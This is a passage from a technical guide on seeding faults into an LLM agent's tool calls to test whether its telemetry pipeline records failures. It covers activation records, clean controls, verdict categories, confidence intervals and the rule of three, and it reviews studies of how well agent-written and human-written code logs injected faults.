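The pipeline's settings should match production as closely as possible. Test environments often store every trace because there are so few, so they can't show whether the production sampler would have discarded the failure. The tester should copy the sampling rules, queue sizes, redaction rules and alert rules, then leave them unchanged until the last run.

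### Activation records and clean controls

The injector writes an entry in the activation record when the fault takes effect, for example when the stand-in receives a request and begins to withhold its reply. The entry should contain the type of fault, the boundary, the start and end times, the number of requests affected and an identifier for the run. The injector should save the entry on a different machine from the agent and must not send it through the team's collector.

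Testers should also check that the fault had the intended effect. Gaikwad's draft tells them to discard any trial in which the size of the fault differs from the plan by more than 10%. If the fault is a truncated reply, the stand-in can measure its size by counting the bytes it sent. Caching can prevent a fault from firing, because an agent that already has an answer in its cache won't send a request. The draft therefore requires testers to turn caching off or use inputs that avoid it.

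A language model's output varies between runs, so the agent may search in the faulty run but answer from memory in the clean control. The tester can run several controls, or replay recorded model replies so that the agent takes the same steps every time. Replaying gives a cleaner comparison but doesn't show how the real model reacts when a tool fails, which may affect what the agent logs.

Runs can also interfere with each other. Many programs contain a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a service after repeated failures and could prevent the next planted fault from firing. An alerting system may suppress a second alert that resembles the first. Gaikwad's remedy is a quiet period after each fault, long enough for the measurements to return to normal and any alerts to clear. Planting one fault at a time also makes it much easier to match each record to its fault.

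### Waiting, searching and classifying

A record takes time to reach the backend, so the tester must decide in advance how long to wait. With the default settings described earlier, a library may hold a span for five seconds and a collector may retry for five minutes. To test a claim of "within two minutes", the tester could search at two minutes and again at ten, to separate most late records from lost ones. Without a fixed time, a tester who hoped for a pass could keep looking until the record turned up. Gaikwad's draft likewise requires testers to declare the timeout and the signal that counts as detection before the first trial, and changing the signal afterwards invalidates the series.

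Calling ForceFlush, a command in OpenTelemetry libraries that exports all unsent spans immediately, makes a test faster. That is fine when testing only the collector and backend. But if the production code never calls ForceFlush, a test that does will skip the wait in the queue, which is one of the places where records disappear.

The tester then queries the backend's programming interface directly and also searches the dashboard that engineers normally use. The direct query shows whether the backend stored the record. Dashboards add filters, groupings and default time ranges, any of which can hide a stored record. The tester should also run the same query on the clean control, without any condition that requires an error. If the query can't find the control's span, which certainly exists, an empty result for the faulty run doesn't show that the record is missing.

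For each activated fault, the tester looks for a record with the right run identifier, step and time, and assigns a verdict.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Absent | No matching record by the final search |
| Late | The record arrives after the time in the claim |
| Incomplete | The record shows a failure, but lacks a detail that the claim promises |
| Shown as success | The record arrives without any sign of failure in the fields that the claim names |
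| Attributed to the wrong step | An error appears, but on a step other than the one where the fault occurred |
| Correct | The record arrives on time and meets every part of the claim |

A record can be both late and incomplete, in which case the tester should note both problems but count the fault once.

Wrong attribution is the hardest to judge. Another Internet-Draft, *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026), distinguishes the root-cause event, which introduced a defect, from the exposure event, which made it visible. Suppose the altered "thirty days" goes into a draft email and a later check rejects the email. An error recorded on the check is accurate, but an engineer who started there might spend an hour investigating the email-writing step. The activation record settles the attribution because it shows that the search reply was wrong.

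### One timeout, from injection to verdict

The details of this example are invented. The tester puts a stand-in database behind the returns assistant's tool server and tells it to withhold its first reply. The assistant gives each conversation an ID, which the test program copies into the activation record after the run:

```
run:             R-0417
conversation:    c-58213
question:        How long does Quillmark Paper accept returns?
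fault:           database withholds its reply
boundary:        tool server to database
took effect:     14:03:07.412 UTC
client gave up:  14:03:17.415 UTC
requests hit:    1
switched off:    14:03:20.000 UTC
```

The claim under test is the one at the start of this section, so the tester searches at 14:05:17, two minutes after the timeout. The query is in TraceQL, a language for searching traces, and covers the period from 14:03:00 to 14:03:30:

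```
{ span.gen_ai.tool.name = "supplier_search" && status = error }
```

It finds nothing. The span might be missing, or it might be there without an error status, so the tester removes the second condition:

```
{ span.gen_ai.tool.name = "supplier_search" }
```

This time the backend returns one span. It ran from 14:03:07.38 to 14:03:17.44, which covers the times in the activation record, and its trace contains conversation c-58213. No other test was running, and the clocks on the two machines differ by less than 0.02 seconds, far too little to cause a mix-up.

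| Field | Expected | Delivered | Clean control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span name | `execute_tool supplier_search` | `execute_tool supplier_search` | `execute_tool supplier_search` |
| Duration | About 10 s | 10.06 s | 0.31 s |
| Status | Error | Unset | Unset |
| `error.type` | timeout | Missing | Missing |

A second search at 14:13:17 finds the same span and no separate error from the tool server, so the verdict is "shown as success". The record was delivered, so neither a larger queue nor a different sampling rate would help. The team must change the tool's code to report the timeout as an error. After the repair, the tester repeats both the faulty run and the control, partly because the agent may now behave differently. When it receives an error, it might retry the search or tell the employee that it couldn't check.

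The ten-second duration is unusual compared with the control run, and a tester who had only the activation record for comparison might have taken it as good evidence of a timeout. But the claim specified an error status, and no one had set an alert on slow searches. Counting the duration as a pass now would mean changing the claim to fit the result.

### The circular test

If the injector had also written `fault = true` into the search span, finding that mark would show only that the span reached the backend. It would not show that the pipeline records timeouts, because a real timeout has no injector to write the mark.

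Seyedghorban and colleagues built llmmas-otel for their ChatDev experiment. A developer marks the boundaries in an existing multi-agent program, and llmmas-otel creates OpenTelemetry spans there and can inject faults at the same points. It can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents. It can also make a tool call time out, return a malformed reply or fail as though the tool were not installed, and make a model call hit a rate limit or a network error. When llmmas-otel injects a fault, it adds `llmmas.fault.injected=true` to the affected span, along with the type of fault and the rule that triggered it.

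The paper compares a normal run with a faulty one to see how far the disturbance spreads. In a small demonstration with two agents, a one-second delay to a model call lengthened the run by about 1.05 seconds on average, while the same delay to the message between the agents lengthened it by about 1.3 seconds. Researchers need to know which step they disturbed to make such comparisons, and a label on the span is a convenient way to identify it. The paper doesn't offer the label as evidence that ordinary monitoring would notice a fault.

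Using llmmas-otel for a recording test could also hide gaps in the team's instrumentation, because the tool creates spans of its own. A search that normally leaves no span would have one during the test, so the tester would not learn that the span is usually missing.

Gaikwad's draft allows the injector to affect the monitoring system only through the behaviour of the service itself, and treats a measurement as invalid if the injector sends any other signal. AgentChaosBench, a collection of faulty agent traces covered in a later section, removes injection marks and fault labels before anyone tries to diagnose the fault. A tester using llmmas-otel's faults could similarly move the labels into the activation record, delete them from the spans before export, and rely on the team's own instrumentation. Deleting them at the end of the test would be too late, since a sampling or alert rule might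 already have reacted to them. The tester could still match each span to its fault by run identifier and time, as in the timeout example.

A human or AI reviewer can also learn what to look for from other clues, such as an error message that contains "simulated timeout" or a server named `fault-injector-2`. A neutral marker, such as a meaningless reference number in an error message, is acceptable as long as the tester uses it only to find the record, not as evidence that the record shows a failure.

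If the test program starts the trace itself and flags it as "sampled", an agent with default settings will keep the trace, so the test bypasses the agent's head sampler. It is safer for the test program to let the agent start the trace and look up the trace ID afterwards.

A sham run, in which the injector stays in place but passes every message through unchanged, can catch leaks that the tester hasn't thought of. If the records still show a failure, or differ from those of a run with no injector, the injector is leaving traces.

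### How the Internet-Drafts and AWS's guidance compare

Gaikwad's draft procedure, from August 2026, is the closest published match to the one described here, but it tests for a different kind of fault. Its companion draft, *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), defines a fault as a controlled, reversible shift in a measure of a model service's behaviour, such as the share of requests it refuses or the share of answers that its sources don't support. One timed-out search would barely change such a measure. Gaikwad's procedure also tests a broader system, which includes the classifiers, thresholds and alert rules that determine whether a problem is flagged.

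Gaikwad gives the usual reason for planting faults, that undetected faults "leave no trace" in production records. His procedure puts all undetected faults in one category, which is enough to compare two configurations of a monitoring system but not to identify which part of the pipeline needs repair. The draft sets no pass mark and calls for at least twenty trials for each combination of fault and conditions. The next section covers what conclusions a given number of trials can support.

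Pei's draft, from July 2026, sets out what an agent's records should contain, which makes it a useful source of claims to test, although it contains no injection procedure. Every event must have a session identifier, a sequence number, the actor responsible and one of five statuses: started, ok, error, cancelled or unknown. Tool calls and tool results are separate events, so a process that stops unexpectedly during a search could leave a call without a result, whereas an unfinished OpenTelemetry span would leave no record. A gap in the sequence numbers might also indicate lost records, but it isn't proof, because the draft requires the numbers only to increase, not to increase by one. The draft also separates directly observed evidence from an agent's own account of what it did, so a seeded test should not count a sentence such as "I searched the contracts" as a record of a successful search.

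All three drafts come from individual authors, and the IETF warns that such documents should be cited only as work in progress. The three drafts expire in January and February 2027 unless someone updates or replaces them.

AWS's guidance is mainly about whether the agent copes with a failure. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises teams to write down, for each scenario, which fallback should start, how much loss of capability they will accept, and how long recovery should take. It also advises them to run the tests at least monthly outside production, block a release when a test fails, and hold quarterly game days, on which the operations team deliberately causes failures and practises its response. Throughout, teams use an AWS monitoring product to observe the system and confirm that detection works, so they judge the results from the telemetry, as teams often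 do in chaos engineering.

A team that already follows this advice can test its records in the same runs by keeping an activation record and stating in each scenario's criteria which record should reach the backend. AWS also suggests turning every production incident into a permanent test. The incidents that engineers couldn't reconstruct from the logs are probably the best to start with.

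## What do the numbers from a seeded test mean?

Once every activated fault has a verdict, the tester can calculate the recording rate, which is the share of activated faults that have a matching delivered record.

The numbers in this test are invented. The returns assistant's team has fixed its search tool so that a timeout counts as an error. The team then plans 12 runs for each of five fault types. For the last type, the tester kills the tool server one second after a failed call and looks for the server's own span.

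| Fault type | Planned | Activated | Delivered records | Records with an error status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Error response | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Truncated reply | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Empty result | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Process killed before sending | 12 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 58 | 51 | 40 |

The recording rate is 51/58, or 88%. In two runs the agent answered from memory, so no call failed and nothing triggered the kill. Dividing by the 60 planned faults would give 85%, but it would count two events that never happened as recording failures. The difference is larger within the last fault type, where 4 out of 12 is 33% but 4 out of 10 is 40%. Mutation testers likewise leave out mutants that behave exactly like the original program. In an example from the textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), leaving out one such mutant raises a test suite's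 score from 25% to 33%.

Leaving faults out of the denominator also lets the tester inflate the rate, perhaps without meaning to. After a long search for a missing record, the tester may decide that the fault probably never fired. Excluding the six killed processes whose records are missing would raise the rate for that type from 40% to 100%. Only the activation record can justify an exclusion, and the tester should settle all exclusions before searching the backend.

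### Recorded, and recorded as a failure

Of the 51 delivered records, 40 have an error status, so the telemetry recorded 69% (40/58) of the activated faults as failures. Dividing by 51 instead would give 78%, but that figure covers only the records that arrived, and it would rise if the pipeline lost mislabelled records.

The gap between 88% and 69% comes entirely from the empty results. OpenTelemetry's conventions don't normally count an empty result as an error, so if the team claimed only to store the number of items, those 11 records may be correct. Without that fault type, the share recorded as failures is 40/46, or 87%. The team can defend either 69% or 87%, provided it decided before the test which faults should produce an error status.

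The recording rate alone can be misleading. Before the repair, the recording rate for timeouts would have been 100%, even though none of their spans had an error status.

### Confidence intervals for a recording rate

If the team ran the same test again, chance alone would change the result somewhat. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, should include the true rate about 95% of the time. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate and $n$ for the number of activated faults, the usual textbook interval is

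$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 12 records out of 12, this gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which would imply that 12 runs are enough to prove the pipeline records every failure. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the formula can also fail with much larger samples. When the true rate is 0.5%, the supposed 95% interval includes it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The same happens at 99.5%, which is about the recording rate a team would hope for.

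For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or one that gives very similar results. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate $p$ for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The textbook formula estimates the amount of chance variation from the observed rate, which is why the interval shrinks to nothing at 100%. Wilson's method uses the variation that each candidate rate would produce. Solving for $p$, with $z = 1.96$, gives the two ends of the interval:

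$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 51 out of 58, the interval runs from about 77% to 94%. For the 40 faults recorded as failures, it runs from 56% to 79%. A shortcut that works well for samples above 40 is to add two successes and two failures, then use the textbook formula. This changes 51 out of 58 to 53 out of 62, which also gives 77% to 94%.

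The interval for the killed processes, 4 out of 10, runs from 17% to 69%. The team has learned that the pipeline often loses these records, but knows only very roughly how often.

### The rule of three

Three of the fault types have a perfect score of 12 out of 12. Suppose the pipeline really misses a share $m$ of such faults. The chance that it records all of them in $n$ independent runs is $(1-m)^n$, the same formula that gave the chance of a sampler discarding every trace of a fault. To find how high the miss rate could plausibly be, the tester looks for the $m$ at which a perfect score would still happen 5% of the time:

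$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 12 runs, $m$ is about 22%. A pipeline that loses 22% of its timeouts would still record all 12 in about one test in twenty. The 22% is a one-sided 95% limit because it bounds only how high the miss rate could be.

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives $n\ln(1-m) = \ln 0.05$, which is very close to $-3$. For small $m$, $\ln(1-m)$ is approximately $-m$, so

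$$m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without a complication. With 30 or fewer runs, the exact formula is better and hardly more work.

| Runs without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate (exact) | Rule of three |
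|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Twenty trials without a miss, the number Gaikwad's draft requires for each combination of fault and conditions, would therefore still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 14%. The draft allows a shorter series if the tester reports it as screening, and the team's 12 runs per type would qualify only as that. A claim that the pipeline records 99% of timeouts needs about 300 runs without a miss. That may be affordable for a stubbed search tool with replayed model replies, but it would be expensive with a live model.

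The rule applies only when no records are missing. For the empty results, one record in twelve was missing, and the same kind of exact calculation puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 34%.

### The average depends on the mix of faults

The tester chose how many runs to give each fault type, and that choice affects the overall rate. If $r_i$ is the recording rate for type $i$ and $w_i$ is that type's share of all faults, the overall rate is

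$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

The table below applies the team's five rates to different mixes. In the second and fourth rows, the other four types share the remainder equally.

| Mix of faults | Overall recording rate |
|---|---|
| No killed processes (47 of 48) | 98% |
| Killed processes are 5% of faults | 95% |
| The team's test (10 of 58) | 88% |
| Killed processes are 40% of faults | 75% |

The pipeline is the same in every row, so a team could raise its score by ten points by dropping the hardest fault. The average would predict performance in production only if the test contained fault types in the same proportions as production, and few teams know those proportions. *Fault-Based Testing* raises the same objection to scoring a test suite on a random sample of mutants. It calls the necessary assumption implausible and advises aiming for 100% of the sample, so that the score no longer depends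 on the mix. For a recording test, this would mean investigating every missing record, or at least every fault type with a poor recording rate.

Even for a single fault type, the detection rate can depend on how long the tester waits after the failure before killing the process. With the default five seconds between exports, a one-second wait gives roughly a one-in-five chance that the library has already sent the span, and a four-second wait raises that to about four in five. The team's 4 out of 10 is compatible with one in five because the uncertainty interval is so wide. Gaikwad's draft forbids reporting a detection rate without the size of the fault, and the delay before the kill should be reported too.

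The draft also forbids combining results from different configurations. If the team changes the export interval after this test, it has to start a new count for the new setting.

### When runs are not independent

All of these intervals and limits assume that runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. But test runs often share a collector, a backend and a machine, so a single collector crash may lose the records of several runs. Repeating a run can also add very little information. If the tester replays the same model replies and plants the same timeout, the tool's code will probably handle it the same way every time.

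The same problem affects tests of language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), including the textbook interval above, because these tests rarely have many independent samples. The questions are often related, and so are the models' outputs. The paper reports that bootstrap intervals, which resample the test's own results, also perform poorly, and it recommends other methods. Wilson's interval is suited to small samples but still assumes independence.

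Survey statisticians use a rough correction for grouped data. If the runs come in batches of $b$, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (b-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose a team records 60 faults out of 60, in five batches of 12, and the correlation is 0.3. The 60 runs are then worth about 14, and the highest plausible miss rate is 19% instead of 5%. Unfortunately, the team can't estimate the correlation from a perfect score, because every outcome is the same.

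It is better to reduce the dependence beforehand, such as by spreading the runs over several days, restarting the processes between batches and varying the employee's question. Shuffling the fault types also helps, since a brief collector outage then won't hit only one of them. The tester should also record each run's batch. If the six missing records of killed processes all came from one afternoon, a problem with the collector that day would be a more likely cause than the unsent queue.

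### Accidental matches

A pipeline can also score higher than it should. Suppose a less careful tester accepts any error in the run's trace as evidence that the telemetry recorded the fault as a failure. Some traces contain an unrelated error, such as a failed attempt to load the employee's profile picture, and the tester would then count the fault as recorded even if the telemetry missed it.

Clean controls show how often this happens. If a share $f$ of the control runs contain a matching error, and such errors are equally common in the faulty runs and unrelated to the fault, the observed rate is

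$$r_{\text{observed}} = r + (1-r)f \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{r_{\text{observed}} - f}{1-f}$$

where $r$ is the share of faults that the telemetry really recorded as failures. If the team's 69% had come from this loose rule, and 6 of 60 controls contained an error, the corrected figure would be about 66%. A stricter rule that requires the right step, time and error type is better than a correction, because it also shows which of the matches are real.

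The rule of three also applies to the controls. Finding no accidental match in 12 clean runs is still consistent with a false-match rate as high as 22%, so a team that runs 60 faults and only a few controls knows much less about false matches than about misses. Gaikwad's draft requires fault-free observation for at least as long as the total time under fault. It also requires anyone who publishes a detection delay to publish the corresponding false-detection rate.

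### Estimating real faults from seeded ones

A recording rate describes planted faults, but a team would usually rather know how many real failures it is missing. Harlan Mills's seeding method can estimate that number. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a Polytechnic Institute of New York report for the US Air Force, credits the original suggestion to Mills's internal memoranda. The arithmetic comes from an older method in wildlife biology, where researchers tag some of the fish in a lake, release them, and later check what share of a new catch has tags.

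Suppose a team plants 50 faults in a month of test traffic. A reviewer who doesn't know where they are reads the telemetry and finds 40 of them, along with 24 real failures. If the reviewer finds real failures at the same rate as planted ones, the total number of real failures, $N$, satisfies

$$\frac{24}{N} = \frac{40}{50} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{24 \times 50}{40} = 30$$

The reviewer found 24 of these 30, so 6 remain unseen.

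Small numbers make the estimate rough. The Wilson interval for 40 out of 50 is 67% to 89%, which implies 27 to 36 real failures, 3 to 12 of them unseen. This range leaves out the chance variation in the 24 failures that were seen. An example in the 1977 report is much less precise, because two sets of 25 errors have only 4 in common. The estimated total there is 156, with a 90% interval from 88 to 328.

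The more serious weakness is the assumption that real and seeded faults are equally easy to find. Suppose the reviewer finds 80% of seeded faults, which are mostly clear timeouts, but only 40% of real failures, many of which look like successes. The 24 real failures found would then be 40% of a total of 60, leaving 36 unseen instead of 6. The reviewer would still count 40 seeded faults and 24 real failures, so could not detect the mistake from the data. *Fault-Based Testing* compares this to estimating the number of trout in a lake by tagging chub, which works only if both fish are equally easy to catch. A later section covers the evidence on how closely seeded faults resemble real ones.

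*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* suggests sorting errors by difficulty and estimating each category separately. This helps with moderately difficult errors, but in the paper's worked example the search found none of the 200 hard ones, so the method gave no estimate for them. Teams that read logs have the same problem with silent failures, because reviewers can't find a failure that left no evidence in the telemetry, however many timeouts the team plants.

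The report also describes a version without planted faults, which it credits to M. Hyman. Two people look for errors independently, and the overlap between their lists replaces the seeded faults. A team could try this with failures found in telemetry and failures that users reported. If both sources tend to miss the same failures, the estimate will be too low. If they tend to catch different kinds, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

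*Fault-Based Testing* still considers an estimate with known weaknesses better than a guess, and suggests comparing several estimates made in different ways. But it rules out the method when someone has designed the tests to catch particular seeded faults. The same objection applies when a team has adjusted its instrumentation until its planted timeouts appear, because those timeouts are now easier to find than failures nobody thought to plant.

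## Does the software log the fault in the first place?

Many programs create no record when something fails, which leaves the monitoring pipeline nothing to collect. Coding agents, which are LLM agents that write and edit software, now produce a growing share of code. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Chongqing University and Microsoft, tested what such code logs in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* They had coding agents build whole applications, caused faults in them and searched the logs for evidence of the faults. The experiment tested the software that agents write, so its results don't show how often a trace of an agent's own run would miss a failure.

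### Thirteen faults in 200 generated systems

The researchers prepared 200 specifications for microservice applications, which consist of small services that call each other over a network. They based the designs on real systems in fields such as e-commerce, healthcare and logistics. Agents using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each built all 200 applications. The researchers ran the applications on Kubernetes, a platform that starts, restarts and connects programs across many machines. After checking that the services were healthy, they sent test traffic and used a tool called Chaos Mesh to inject faults.

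Their measure is the Fault Signals Rate:

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{\text{faults with explicit, fault-specific evidence in the logs}}{\text{all injected faults}}$$

For each fault type, the researchers listed the log evidence that would count as logging the fault. One matching entry is enough, and it doesn't have to show the root cause. Ordinary request logs and standard status codes don't count unless they explicitly show abnormal behaviour. The results below combine the three models.

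| Injected fault | Evidence that counts | Faults with evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another service returns error 503 | The 503 or the failing service | 14 of 51 | 27.5% |
| Service killed | A restart or start-up | 122 of 600 | 20.3% |
| Cache killed | Refused or reset connection | 55 of 321 | 17.1% |
| Cache slow | Timeout or cache delay | 46 of 321 | 14.3% |
| Queue slow | Timeout, or slow sending or reading | 18 of 198 | 9.1% |
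| Service's network traffic delayed | Timeout or delay | 53 of 600 | 8.8% |
| Database killed | Refused connection or fatal error | 32 of 420 | 7.6% |
| Queue killed | Failed connection | 15 of 198 | 7.6% |
| Database slow | Timeout or slow query | 25 of 420 | 6.0% |
| Another service slow | Timeout or slow response | 3 of 51 | 5.9% |
| Network packets corrupted | Reset connection or network error | 10 of 555 | 1.8% |
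| Processor overloaded | High load, slow processing or timeout | 8 of 555 | 1.4% |
| Clock shifted | Wrong time or expired token | 7 of 555 | 1.3% |

The totals add up to 4,845, or 1,615 per model. Each model's share includes 200 killed services, one per specification, but only 140 killed databases and 17 failures of another service, presumably because many of the designs lack those parts.

Tao and colleagues attribute the differences to how faults appear. A refused connection produces an error message automatically, whereas a program has to check for a wrong clock. This explanation fits the top and bottom of the table. But a killed database should be among the most obvious faults, and it left evidence less often than a slow cache did. Perhaps Kubernetes sometimes replaced the database before any request needed it.

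### What the rate includes

The 1,615 faults per model are intended faults, and about a quarter of the generated systems never ran.

| Model | Systems that ran | FSR, all intended faults | FSR, systems that ran | FSR with added guidance, all intended faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 4.95% | 6.56% | 13.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.32% | 8.28% | 7.31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 13.99% | 20.62% | 16.53% |

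For GPT-5.5, the two rates without guidance imply that about 395 of the 1,615 faults were in systems that never ran. These faults never took effect, so a recording rate would exclude them. The column for systems that ran therefore measures logging better, and its highest value is 20.62%.

Some faults may have had no effect even in the systems that ran. The paper describes a health check and continuous traffic, but no check that each fault took effect. Network software normally resends corrupted packets, and a lightly used service may have processor time to spare. The three faults at the bottom of the table, which make up a third of the total, are the least certain to have had an effect. Leaving them out raises the combined rate only from 8.4% to 12%, so they can't explain most of the missing evidence.

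The rate could also be too high because of accidental matches. The paper describes no control runs without a fault, so readers can't tell how often the accepted evidence appears anyway. For example, a service writes a start-up message every time it starts, and some services may log the delay of every request. The researchers repeated each experiment five times and reported averages, which reduces random variation but not accidental matches.

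### A log line that doesn't identify the fault

One of the paper's examples is a service that kept logging requests while its clock was wrong. The entries contained the normal status code 201, which means "created", and no sign of a time mismatch. An invented entry of this kind might come from an order service whose clock Chaos Mesh has set back by ten minutes:

```
2026-05-12T09:21:40Z INFO order-service POST /orders status=201 duration_ms=18
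```

The actual time was 09:31:40. The entry reached the log store intact, and it names the service, the request and the result. An engineer would read it as a normal order placed at 09:21. An entry that identified the fault might look like this:

```
2026-05-12T09:21:40Z WARN order-service clock_offset_s=-600 compared_with=database
```

The service could write that line only if it compared its clock with another one, and few programmers have a reason to add such a check. More detail in the first entry wouldn't help, since nothing in the program detects that the time is wrong.

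It is also debatable whether anything failed. The service created the order, and if no one relies on the time, the fault did no harm. The Fault Signals Rate still counts it as a miss. If another service later rejected the order as out of date, that service might write the first useful log entry.

### Whether traces would have shown more

The researchers searched only logs, because traces and metrics were often incomplete or absent in the generated systems. They acknowledge that their rules may also reject entries with partial or indirect information. For example, if requests that normally take 18 milliseconds start taking three seconds, an engineer can tell that something is wrong even though no entry names a cause. The Fault Signals Rate therefore understates what a patient investigator could find, and is probably closer to what an alert rule that searches for error messages would find.

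An experiment on OpenStack, an open-source platform for running cloud services, shows how much evidence of failure can exist outside the logs. In *Run-time Failure Detection via Non-intrusive Event Analysis*, Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2023) recorded the messages that OpenStack's components sent each other. They used fault-free runs to derive rules about which messages should follow which, then injected faults and treated any broken rule as a sign of failure. The rules had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.53 for OpenStack's own failure logging. F1 combines precision (here, the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of failures found), and a perfect score is 1.

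The method finds missing messages, which an error log can easily miss. It requires a record of the messages and enough normal runs for comparison, but no changes inside the components. A team that doubts its coding agent's log messages could similarly record traffic between services. A later section covers whether a person or model can then recognise the fault.

### Where to log and what to log

In a companion experiment, Tao and colleagues took existing code from 10 open-source and 8 industrial repositories. They removed only the logging, tracing and metrics code from 1,223 instances and asked the agents to put it back. The agents could read the whole repository. Because the researchers had the original code, they could score two things separately.

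The position score is an F1 score that compares where the agent and the original programmers put logging statements, using the surrounding code to match up places. The content score, also an F1 score, compares the words in their messages and variable names, but only in places where both have a statement.

| Instructions to the agent | GPT-5.5 position / content | Claude Opus 4.8 position / content | Gemini 3.5 Flash position / content |
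|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of logging | 0.551 / 0.357 | 0.580 / 0.294 | 0.278 / 0.237 |
| Explicit request to improve observability | 0.505 / 0.260 | 0.528 / 0.291 | 0.307 / 0.197 |
| Examples from the same file | 0.594 / 0.383 | 0.633 / 0.398 | 0.448 / 0.367 |

Position scores are higher throughout, and the paper concludes that agents are better at knowing where to log than what to log. That is plausible, but the message score is also more demanding, because a message can lose marks for saying the same thing in different words, while position depends only on whether a log statement is there. The researchers also point out that the original code isn't an ideal answer, because programmers often add log statements only after an incident.

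Asking agents for better observability mostly led them to write more logging statements. GPT-5.5's average rose from 2.1 to 4.9 statements per instance, but the precision of their content fell from 0.33 to 0.20. Examples from the same file worked better, probably because they showed the agent which details that project's logs include.

The paper presents the low content scores and the low Fault Signals Rates as consistent with each other, but the three models rank in opposite order on the two measures. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest content score without instructions and the highest Fault Signals Rate, while GPT-5.5 had the highest content score and the lowest rate. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but code with human-looking log statements may not record more faults.

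### Adding guidance

The researchers also wrote instructions for the agent, based on about 200 code changes that experienced engineers had made to diagnose and fix production failures. The instructions included adding instrumentation around calls to other services and recording timeouts, retry counts and the causes of exceptions.

The Fault Signals Rate rose by 8.67 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.54 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the highest rate, 16.53%. Content scores in the restoration experiment rose by at most 0.012.

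These rates again cover all intended faults, and the paper doesn't report how many systems ran with the guidance. If more systems ran than before, the rates could rise without any change in the logging. This can't explain the result for GPT-5.5, because its original logging would have reached only about 6.6% even if every system had run. It could explain the whole gain for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because their rates with guidance are still below their original rates for running systems.

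Coding agents also often fail to follow instructions about logging in ordinary projects. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, compared 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents with 3,276 from people. Explicit logging instructions were rare (4.7%), and agents failed to follow logging requests 67% of the time, regardless of how specific they were. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the agents' logging, usually without comment.

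That study also compares agents with human programmers, which the fault-injection experiment does not do. Agents changed logging less often than people in 58.4% of the projects, but where both added log statements, agents added 30% more per thousand lines of code. Counting log statements can't show whose code would have recorded a fault.

### Earlier tests of human-written software

Logging code written by people also misses many failures. In the 2010 paper *Assessing and Improving the Effectiveness of Logs*, Cinque, Cotroneo and colleagues proposed injecting bugs into a program's source code to test whether its logs would report the effects, and tried this on three widely used systems.

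Pecchia's 2011 doctoral thesis describes a larger set of experiments. A tool made one small change to the source code, such as deleting a function call or assigning a wrong value. The altered program ran under a test workload, and a separate program, the Test Manager, determined whether it had crashed, hung or produced wrong output. A failure counted as logged if the log contained at least one entry that didn't appear in fault-free runs. The fault-free runs served as clean controls, and the Test Manager provided a record of failures that was independent of the log.

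In *How Bad Can a Bug Get?*, Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019) similarly injected 911 bugs into OpenStack, one at a time. The bugs were of five common kinds, chosen from the project's own problem reports. To detect failures, the test program looked for errors returned by OpenStack and checked directly whether, for example, a new virtual machine had started. A failure counted as logged if any log message had the severity "ERROR" or "CRITICAL". Warnings didn't count, because fault-free runs produced plenty of them but no "ERROR" or "CRITICAL" messages.

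| Software | Bugs injected | Failures | Failures not logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, a web server | 8,200 | 1,101 | 65.8% |
| OpenDDS, a messaging system | 4,123 | 1,023 | 51.9% |
| MySQL, a database | 43,139 | 15,102 | 64.4% |
| OpenStack | 911 | 480 | 8.5% |

The OpenDDS figure combines the logs of the sending and receiving machines. Each log alone missed about two thirds or more of the failures. *Log-based software monitoring* (2019), a survey of research on logs, reports that the earlier experiments found no trace of failures in most cases.

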